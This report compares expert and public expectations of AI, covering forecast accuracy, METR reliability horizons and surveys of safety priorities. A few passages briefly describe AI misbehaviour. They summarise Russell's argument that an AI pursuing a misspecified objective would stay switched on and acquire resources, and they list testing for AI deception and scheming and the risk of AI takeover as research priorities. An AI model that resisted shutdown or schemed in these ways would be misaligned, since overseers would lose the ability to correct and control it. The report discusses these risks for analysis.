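The public gives more weight to risk than experts do, but this doesn't seem to explain why the public is more negative. With the public's average ratings (risk of 34.7 and benefit of −5.2), the public's formula gives −19.8 and the experts' formula gives −20.1. The results are nearly the same because the experts' lower weight on risk is offset by their lower starting point.

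On average, experts like AI more than the public does because they expect it to be less risky and more useful. The two groups also weigh risk and usefulness differently, but this explains almost none of the average gap. The difference in weights matters more for scenarios that seem very risky.

The formulas don't show whether people's risk ratings lead them to dislike AI or the dislike comes first, though. People who already dislike a technology tend to rate it as both riskier and less useful. Among the German public, those who saw more risk usually saw less benefit, and this link was much weaker among experts. Some of the public's risk ratings may therefore result from a dislike of AI.

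### Experts who are more worried

Not every group of experts is optimistic. Loakman and Lin asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public about AI's overall effect on society. Among practitioners, 46% viewed its present effect negatively and 51% viewed its future effect negatively, compared with 83% and 77% of the public. The five-point difference among practitioners is about four people, too few to show that they expect things to get worse.

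Loakman and Lin suggest that some of the pessimists may stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. How participants were recruited may also explain this result. The researchers advertised the survey online, used industry contacts and encouraged participants to pass it on, which can easily fill a small sample with people who know one another and think alike. About two-thirds of those who first identified themselves as practitioners were academics. In Pew's survey, 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in private companies, so a sample with many academics may be more pessimistic than the field as a whole.

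The experts canvassed by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future centre were more negative than the public on most topics where it published figures for both. The table shows how many expected AI's impact by 2040 to be more negative than positive.

| Area | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 79% | 66% |
| Wealth inequality | 70% | 37% |
| Politics and elections | 67% | 51% |
| Basic human rights | 54% | 41% |
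| Civility in society | 52% | 40% |
| Relationships with others | 46% | 46% |
| Employment opportunities | 43% | 55% |

The table covers the areas that worried people most, so it leaves out topics where experts were more hopeful, such as access to trustworthy information. The expert canvassing was also non-scientific, and global rather than American. Still, the results are a reason to specify which experts are optimistic, and about what. Someone can expect AI to make a country better off overall and still expect it to increase inequality.

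### Where the two groups agree

In LEAP, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters, who were the most optimistic group about AI overall. The Elon figures were lower, but were also similar for experts and the public.

Experts seem less troubled by this prospect. McClain and colleagues found that 57% of the public were extremely or very concerned that AI would lead to less connection between people, compared with 37% of experts. The German experts also thought AI was fairly unlikely to lead to personal loneliness (−22), while the public thought it fairly likely (+26). The agreement may therefore be narrower than the LEAP figures suggest. A person could expect AI to make people worse at forming deep friendships without expecting them to feel lonely, for example if chatbots kept them company.

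Privacy was the top concern of both experts and the public in the Elon comparison. In Pew's surveys, 66% of the public and 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Only about one in ten people in each group thought AI would be good for elections.

The two groups also had similar views on control. Among the public, 55% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, as did 57% of experts. About six in ten of the public and 56% of experts worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. Most people in both groups also doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively.

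### Knowledge and experience

Evidence is mixed on the simplest explanation for the gap, which is that experts know more about AI, so the public would become more optimistic if it learned more. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits. Brauner and colleagues, however, cite research linking technological competence and familiarity with AI to greater trust in it.

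Experts are also more pessimistic than the public on some points. In Pew's survey, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs, compared with 33% of the public. The German experts thought it far more likely than the public did that AI would favour certain groups of people (+67 against +13). Knowing more about AI seems to affect which harms people expect, not just make them less worried.

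Loakman and Lin conclude that the public needs to be better informed. But the 30% of their public sample who worked in technology outside AI didn't answer significantly differently from the rest, which doesn't support the idea that a general technical background is enough to make people optimistic. The comparison included only about 64 technology workers, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

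Experience of AI has somewhat better evidence behind it. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared US adults with staff at Anthropic. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, for tasks that suit it. Among Anthropic staff, 59% said so. The staff also expected much more from future AI:

- 91% of them expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.
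- Over half thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of at least four-fifths of the work they do now. Only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs.

Someone who has watched AI finish a day's work in two hours has good reason to expect more from it than someone who has used it to reword an email. But people who were already enthusiastic about AI are more likely to join an AI company, and software work suits AI unusually well, so we can't tell how much of the difference in expectations comes from experience. Using AI doesn't guarantee a positive view of it, either. More than half of Loakman and Lin's public respondents used chatbots, yet 83% thought AI was bad for society.

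More experience with AI might make some people more worried. In both of Sacher and colleagues' groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. If US workers came to share Anthropic staff's view of what AI can do, they might become more hopeful about scientific discoveries and more afraid for their jobs.

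### Money and trust

Many experts earn their living from AI, which gives them a reason to think well of it and to expect it to benefit them personally. They may be right about the personal benefit. An AI researcher whose salary has doubled and a translator who has lost half their clients can give opposite answers to Pew's question about personal benefit without either being biased.

Financial interest doesn't seem to be the main cause of optimism. Superforecasters qualify through their forecasting records and needn't work in AI, so they probably have less to gain from it, but in LEAP they were more optimistic than the experts, at 69.8% against 57.5%. There are only about 60 of them, so the difference could be partly chance, but it is hard to see how financial interest could explain such a high figure. LEAP's early surveys also found few differences between the forecasts of computer scientists,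 economists, industry staff and policy researchers, though those forecasts were mostly about how fast AI would advance and spread, not whether it would be good.

Financial interest may have more effect on what people think of AI companies. The gap in confidence between university and industry experts fits this, though people who distrust companies may also prefer to work at universities. Loakman and Lin found that 31% of practitioners thought companies should be able to train AI on copyrighted material without explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. They note that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, since easier access to data could help their careers.

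Distrust of companies can't explain much of the overall gap, because experts share it. In Pew's surveys, 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That four-point difference is too small to account for the 39-point difference in optimism, unless distrust affects the two groups very differently. This is possible, since someone who can choose which AI to use and knows how it fails has less need to trust the company that made it.

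More recent data on trust cover only the public. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that in the Anthropic Public Record, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. The public may therefore be more willing to listen to experts who don't work for AI companies.

Experts and the public differ much more in how much they trust AI itself. According to Rob Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, 51% of experts would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13% of the public. But this is almost the same disagreement, since people who expect AI to do good will naturally trust it more.

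### Different pictures of "AI"

Experts and the public may also be thinking of different things when they answer questions about AI. Yam told Wiblin that nearly 80% of experts thought people in the US interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day, while 27% of US adults thought so. The experts were probably counting the AI inside search engines, maps and social media feeds, which many people don't notice. Pew's latest figures at the time of the September 2025 interview showed that 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT.

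Yam also said that a notable share of people who described AI's risks in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She couldn't remember any film that portrayed smartphones as sinister. The German results are consistent with this, because experts thought it much more unlikely than the public did that AI would become conscious or destroy humanity. But some AI researchers also take the risk of extinction seriously, so people who mention it haven't necessarily confused AI with a film.

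If much of the disagreement comes from picturing AI differently, the gap should shrink when questions are more specific, and sometimes it does. In Pew's surveys, the public was 25 points more likely than experts to expect fewer jobs overall, but about three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers. In the German study, the two groups' average feelings about the 71 scenarios had a correlation of 0.86, so they largely agreed on which scenarios were better or worse. But a correlation can be high even if one group is more negative about almost everything, and large gaps remained on some specific scenarios, such as AI deciding on medical treatments (+39 for experts and −15 for the public).

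Researchers could test this explanation directly by giving a random half of each group a precise description of the AI in question, asking the other half only about "AI", and comparing the gap between experts and the public in the two halves. None of these studies did this, so the explanation is plausible but mostly untested.

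## How have earlier expectations compared with what arrived?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would get better at maths and coding. AI has also become better at ordinary work, but is much less dependable there than its results in maths suggest. Most forecasts about health, wealth and political order can't be checked for years, and a forecaster's good record on earlier questions is only weak evidence that these forecasts are right.

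### Results that came early

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear war took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions out of 172 that now have answers. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI had reached by July 2025.

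| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A low probability isn't necessarily a mistake, since events with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time, but here all four events happened. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 1 in 500 by the experts' numbers and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. The events were linked, because faster progress in language models makes all four more likely. Each group therefore made something closer to one big mistake than four separate ones, and the superforecasters' mistake was bigger.

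Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did worse than they would have by either assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend line.

LEAP's experts made a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a November and December 2025 survey in which panellists predicted the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one quarter of the year.

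According to a reader's comment on the post, that set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. No earlier model had solved more than one, though together they had solved three. A model that could solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about one time in 20, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. However, the record is the best score by any of many models on any of several question sets, which makes a lucky high score more likely.

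### Forecasters who were nearly right

Not everyone underestimated AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. The median forecasts were close to the actual results on most of the five benchmarks related to AI research. Most of the forecasters had found the survey through a newsletter or social media.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
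|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters had some advantages over those in the 2022 tournament. They were forecasting only about a year ahead, and some answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. They also expected rapid progress, with half predicting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. People who always expect rapid progress will look accurate in a year when progress is rapid, whether or not they can predict a slow one. Within the survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than the others.

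The group did worse on questions about the world outside the benchmarks. It expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but revenue reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given the group an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth the group expected to the correct figure still raises the forecast only to about $22 billion. The group overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

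### Why AI can prove theorems and still make mistakes

AI's mathematical results in late 2026 went far beyond an olympiad medal. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

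In October, OpenAI had released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Kagan-Kans (2026) covers it in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. In December, Anthropic published an AI-generated counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. That proof also passed computer checks, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

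The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize Problem. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of these problems by 2040. If we spread that 60% evenly over the intervening years, only about 6% of it falls before the end of 2026. The median expert correctly thought the result was likely but expected it later. The AAAI members who doubted that scaling would produce AGI may still be right, because proving theorems is only one kind of cognitive work.

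A system can make major discoveries in mathematics without being reliable. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof each time it tries. After 500 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of having found at least one, and a proof checker can pick it out. The 495 or so failures only use up computing power. At the same success rate, someone who asks the AI for one legal opinion and can't check the answer has a 1% chance of getting a correct one.

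AI has progressed fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check, partly because developers can then train models on those results. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR's recent tests included some work of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

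Even the best models can fail at everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models were tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user wants.

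### How METR measures reliability

METR's time horizons show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. Skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI model tries each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.
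4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since AI is usually several times faster than people when it succeeds.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives both figures for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. If we want the model to fail one time in five instead of one time in two, we have to give it tasks less than a fifth as long.

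*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Even people who follow these measurements closely have struggled to predict them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts a January forecast that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the original forecast, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. The measurements are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

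### Delegating a day's work

With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the newest models would fail about half the time on tasks that take a person about three working days. If the ratio between their 50% and 80% horizons is the same as GPT-5's, their 80% horizon is about five hours, which is less than one working day.

METR's type of curve lets us estimate the success rate for other lengths. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of the task, GPT-5's two horizons give:

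success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^0.815)

For an eight-hour task, this gives 26% for GPT-5 and 73% for a model with a 27-hour horizon. The table shows what the second model would mean for someone who has eight hours of work to delegate and does any failed task by hand. It assumes that failures are independent and that spotting them takes no time or effort.

| How the person divides the day | Chance that everything is right | Average time spent redoing work |
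|---|---|---|
| One eight-hour task | 73% | 2.2 hours |
| Two four-hour tasks | 68% | 1.4 hours |
| Eight one-hour tasks | 59% | 0.5 hours |

Splitting the work makes it more likely that something will go wrong, but each failure does less damage. Some work is hard to split, though. Cotra points out that the parts of an eight-hour software task tend to depend on one another, while a month-long project is often easier to break up.

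METR (2026) also cautions that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%, because mistakes are damaging and hard to find. On the curve above, that would limit the 27-hour model to tasks of about 14 minutes. This is only a rough guess, because METR doesn't publish horizons at such high success rates, which would take far more tasks to measure.

Success rates on real work seem to be lower than the curve predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. The curve would predict 73% to 83%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds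 that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the 80% horizon for real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, roughly 18 and 33 times shorter than METR's five hours. Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If so, a task that METR measures at five hours could take a specialist half an hour, and this alone could account for most of the gap. The rest may come from real tasks being vaguer than METR's.

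It also helps to know whether a model fails on the same tasks each time. On tasks of about two hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More recently, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy could have been between 62.5% and 92.5%, depending on how often it failed the other questions.

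LEAP's forecasters underestimated progress here too, at least on METR's tasks. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to predict the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If the horizon is now about five hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass eight hours in early 2027.

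### Benefits so far

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do about 21% more work. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. If AI helps scientists think of ideas faster than they can test them, some of the time saved won't lead to more discoveries.

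People's estimates of how much AI helps them can also be far too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which spent over two months examining the company's internal data, called these answers very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

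Both numbers could be roughly right. If AI makes half of a company's work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the other half, the company as a whole works only 1.8 times as fast.

METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but this is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the speed-up. And a company that develops AI faster hasn't necessarily made anyone else better off.

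Revenue is better evidence that people outside the industry find AI useful, because customers have to pay for it. But the $30.4 billion that surprised Epoch AI's forecasters equals only about 0.1% of the US economy. The figure also leaves out the value people get from free chatbots and doesn't subtract any harm AI does.

Health benefits will take longer to show up. A new drug often needs ten years or more to get from discovery to approval, so one that AI discovered in 2025 might not reach most patients until the mid-2030s. But LEAP's forecasts for infectious disease allow an earlier check. If deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria fell steadily towards the median expert's figures for 2050, there would be about 2.2 million deaths in 2030 with slow AI progress and 1.6 million with rapid progress. A figure near 2.2 million wouldn't prove the rapid forecast wrong, since most of the improvement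 could come later. Changes in aid could also affect the number of deaths, independently of AI.

### Does skill at predicting benchmarks carry over?

People who underestimated AI's test scores may not have underestimated its benefits. The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed, and superforecasters expected 32 times as much.

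Software can improve as soon as a company trains a better model, while hydrogen plants need sites, equipment and customers. Medicine depends on both kinds of progress. AI may design a drug in a week, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to clinics. If a treatment has a 50% chance of being discovered by some date, then a 50% chance of reaching most patients, and then a 50% chance of working well enough to lengthen lives noticeably, the chance of all three is 12.5%. Someone who badly underestimated AI and now considers the discovery certain should raise the overall estimate only to 25%.

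Forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. This is weak evidence, because the forecasters were fairly similar in accuracy and only a few of the questions concerned AI. But it means nobody can yet use the short-term results to decide whose long-term forecasts to believe.

Extending the past trend in US life expectancy to 2100 gives a figure close to what the median expert forecasts if AI progresses rapidly. This method did well over three years in the tournament, but there is no comparable evidence that it works over 77 years.

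Political order is even harder to predict because the most important events are rare. Assuming no change did well in the tournament partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. For LEAP's question about authoritarian governments, the same assumption gives a forecast of two among the ten largest economies in 2040, the same as today. Someone who repeated that forecast every year would have an excellent record but would fail to predict a third country becoming authoritarian.

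## Do these expectations shape safety priorities?

The claim that expectations shape safety priorities has three parts: people who expect different things from AI want different safety work, their expectations cause the difference, and their priorities change what AI companies and governments do. Surveys give the first part some support. Support for the second comes mostly from history and theory, and support for the third comes from a handful of cases.

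### More safety research, whatever the forecast

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much society should prioritise safety research compared with how much it does now. They defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. The share who wanted it prioritised more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Only 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the 19-point rise between those surveys is too large to put down to chance. The further 2-point rise in 2023 could easily be noise.

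The rise may understate the change, because respondents were comparing what they wanted with the present level. A researcher who wanted 2% of AI research to be about safety when the actual share was 1%, and later wanted 5% when it was 3%, would answer "more" both times.

Support for safety research didn't follow forecasts of catastrophe. Researchers' average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell between 2022 and 2023, but their support for safety research didn't. Expectations of extremely good outcomes fell between 2016 and 2022, while support rose. These averages for different years can't show whether the most pessimistic researchers in any one year were also the most supportive of safety research.

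People's forecasts may also assume that the safety work will be done. In the Delphi study that Noetel reports, experts expected practical precautions to bring the chance of catastrophe below 10% for most of the gravest risks. Someone who expects these precautions to be taken could give a low estimate of risk and still consider them essential. A weak correlation between forecasts and priorities therefore wouldn't prove that the two are unrelated.

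Wanting more safety research is also different from wanting slower progress. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. If the people who answered this question and the one about safety research are comparable, at least 35% wanted more safety research but not slower progress.

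More surprisingly, 55% of researchers thought people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. If the samples are again comparable, at least a quarter of researchers must have thought this and also wanted more safety research. These views are compatible, since a researcher might think the public worries about killer robots when it should worry about deepfakes.

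### An important problem that can wait

Grace and colleagues also asked about an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his argument, people give an advanced AI an objective that leaves out something they care about, and the AI pursues the objective at the expense of what they left out. In Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". AAAI's panel calls this the King Midas problem. It adds that an AI can achieve almost any objective more easily if it stays switched on and acquires resources, which would make such a system hard to stop.

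In 2023, 54% of researchers called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But researchers didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than those other problems.

The difficulty could explain this. Suppose solving problem A would prevent ten times as much harm as solving problem B, but a year's work has a 1% chance of solving A and a 20% chance of solving B. A year spent on B would then prevent twice as much harm on average, even though A is far more important.

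Another possible explanation is that researchers who expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2047 prefer to wait until they know what the systems will look like. If this were the main reason, urgency should rise as the expected date gets closer. But researchers in 2022 rated the problem as more urgent than those in 2016 did, although the expected date had moved only from 2061 to 2060. Something else must have changed their minds, perhaps seeing AI systems in everyday use.

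Of the AAAI respondents, 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI, though they could still want AGI. TechSpot also reports that 82% wanted AGI to be publicly owned if private companies develop it, and that 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms are in place. At least 47% must therefore have both put an acceptable balance first and opposed a halt.

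These figures do not show that the 77% chose caution because they thought AGI was far off. Although 76% doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, the overlap between the two groups could be anywhere from 53% to 76% of respondents. At the low end, only about 70% of the doubters would have chosen the cautious goal, compared with 100% of everyone else.

### Which safety work comes first

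O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rank technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 of them rated at least one of 105 research areas on two five-point scales:

- **Importance:** whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of economic damage.
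- **Tractability:** whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two average scores gives the ranking. The table shows the top five areas, with the number of raters for each in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
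| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The ranking is sensitive to individual ratings. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it 3 instead of 5, it would have dropped out of the top five. Agent monitoring has the most reliable score, with nine raters.

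The raters also weren't neutral. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written key papers in each area and encouraged them to rate only what they knew. Most scores therefore probably come from people who had already chosen to work on the subject they rated and are likely to think it matters.

Six of the ten highest-ranked areas involve better tests for dangerous capabilities. We'd expect this from people who think such capabilities are coming soon, but the scoring also favours tests, because $10 million buys a lot of testing in two years. Eight other areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. Two of these, protecting models from theft and understanding how models reason internally, probably need larger and longer programmes.

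A different group of specialists put technical work much lower. In a February 2026 survey, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk chose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more of their community's resources. They favoured advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the US. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14, chosen by 15%. O'Brien and colleagues had deliberately left governance out, so their experts couldn't choose it.

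The leaders most wanted extra effort on the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, with 43 of the 59 wanting more or much more. On average, they favored slightly less effort on the danger of AI itself taking over.

This second result is the best evidence from any expert group that expectations and priorities are correlated. Leaders who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the median leader gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

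The sample is far from typical, though. The median leader put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 25%, compared with 5% or 10% in the surveys of AI researchers. People who think AGI is distant or harmless rarely become leaders in AI safety, and those who worry mainly about present-day harms often work under the label "AI ethics" and were unlikely to attend. One critic objected that the organisers had partly invited people who shared their outlook, then gave them prominent memos arguing for more work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading much of the memos.

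Selecting people with similar expectations also makes the link harder to measure. The leaders' dates for AGI all fell between 2027 and 2045. Those who gave earlier dates tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. With 59 people, the true figure could plausibly be from about −0.48 to zero. A sample that included people who expect AGI in 2100 or never might show a much stronger link.

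### Slower, but not stopped

Americans who expect AI to take jobs are more likely to want the government to restrict it. CBS News found that concern about jobs was especially high among people who favoured restricting AI over promoting it. But some of these people may want restrictions to protect workers rather than to prevent accidents.

Few Americans want to stop AI altogether. In the CBS poll, most wanted to slow it down. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults later in September 2026, reported by Boston 25 News, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

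CBS, however, found that most Americans think the US must develop AI faster than China. The two results are compatible, because people can want their country to be ahead and still rank other goals higher. When a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same autumn made people choose, 73% put safe development above staying ahead. Politicians who cite only the answers about China leave out this preference.

Democrats favor caution more than Republicans do, but it has support in both parties. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and most people in both parties wanted the government to keep it under human control.

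### Which comes first?

None of this shows that expectations cause priorities. Distrust of AI companies may lead someone both to expect layoffs and to want restrictions. People can also choose a priority first and then adopt forecasts that justify it. A biologist who has spent ten years working on engineered viruses has reasons besides the evidence to consider them a serious threat.

Grace and colleagues ran one small experiment in 2023. They showed a random half of the researchers asked about safety research an extra example of it, concerning bias in AI systems. Both halves gave similar answers. Reminding researchers of a familiar harm didn't change their priorities, but the example probably didn't change what they expected from AI either.

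A more direct case comes from AI's history. AAAI's panel recalls that the field went through several "winters", when it fell out of favour after researchers promised too much. Researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and many who worked on machine learning even avoided the term "artificial intelligence". Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over questions about what very capable AI might do. People concerned with immediate harms, such as unfair algorithms, found more support among academic AI researchers and set up their own conferences.

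On this account, disappointed expectations influenced which risks got academic attention for decades. The account comes from participants in the events, and the two groups differed in other ways. But it explains why a researcher might take future risks seriously and still not work on them, because that work could look like the kind of speculation that had embarrassed the field.

The division may be narrowing. In the AAAI survey, 56% of respondents thought the two communities should coordinate more. Judging by the percentages in that section, though, only about 160 people answered. When asked how to tackle AI safety, 72% chose technical research, 74% education and 61% regulation.

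### Promises that turn into requirements

Sociologists have a theory of how expectations produce such effects. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) helped to establish the field. *Promises, promises, promises* (Making Science Public, 2017) explains the field's central idea that expectations are "performative", meaning that describing a future leads people to act in ways that bring it closer, for example by investing in it. Expectations do this above all by attracting allies.

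Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that promises then turn into requirements. The process has roughly four steps:

1. Someone makes a broad promise about a technology, which attracts interest and money.
2. Funders, regulators and users turn the promise into specific requirements.
3. They judge progress against those requirements.
4. The promoters strengthen, weaken or withdraw the promise, and the cycle starts again.

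Suppose a company promises a battery that will make electric planes practical. Investors ask for a certain weight by a certain year, engineers drop work that doesn't help them meet that target, and an airport starts planning chargers. By then, abandoning the battery would break commitments to people who never asked whether the promise was realistic.

Fortune (2025) reports that predictions of AGI's arrival help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, notes that large companies and governments are making important decisions based on what they think AGI will entail, even though researchers disagree about what the term means.

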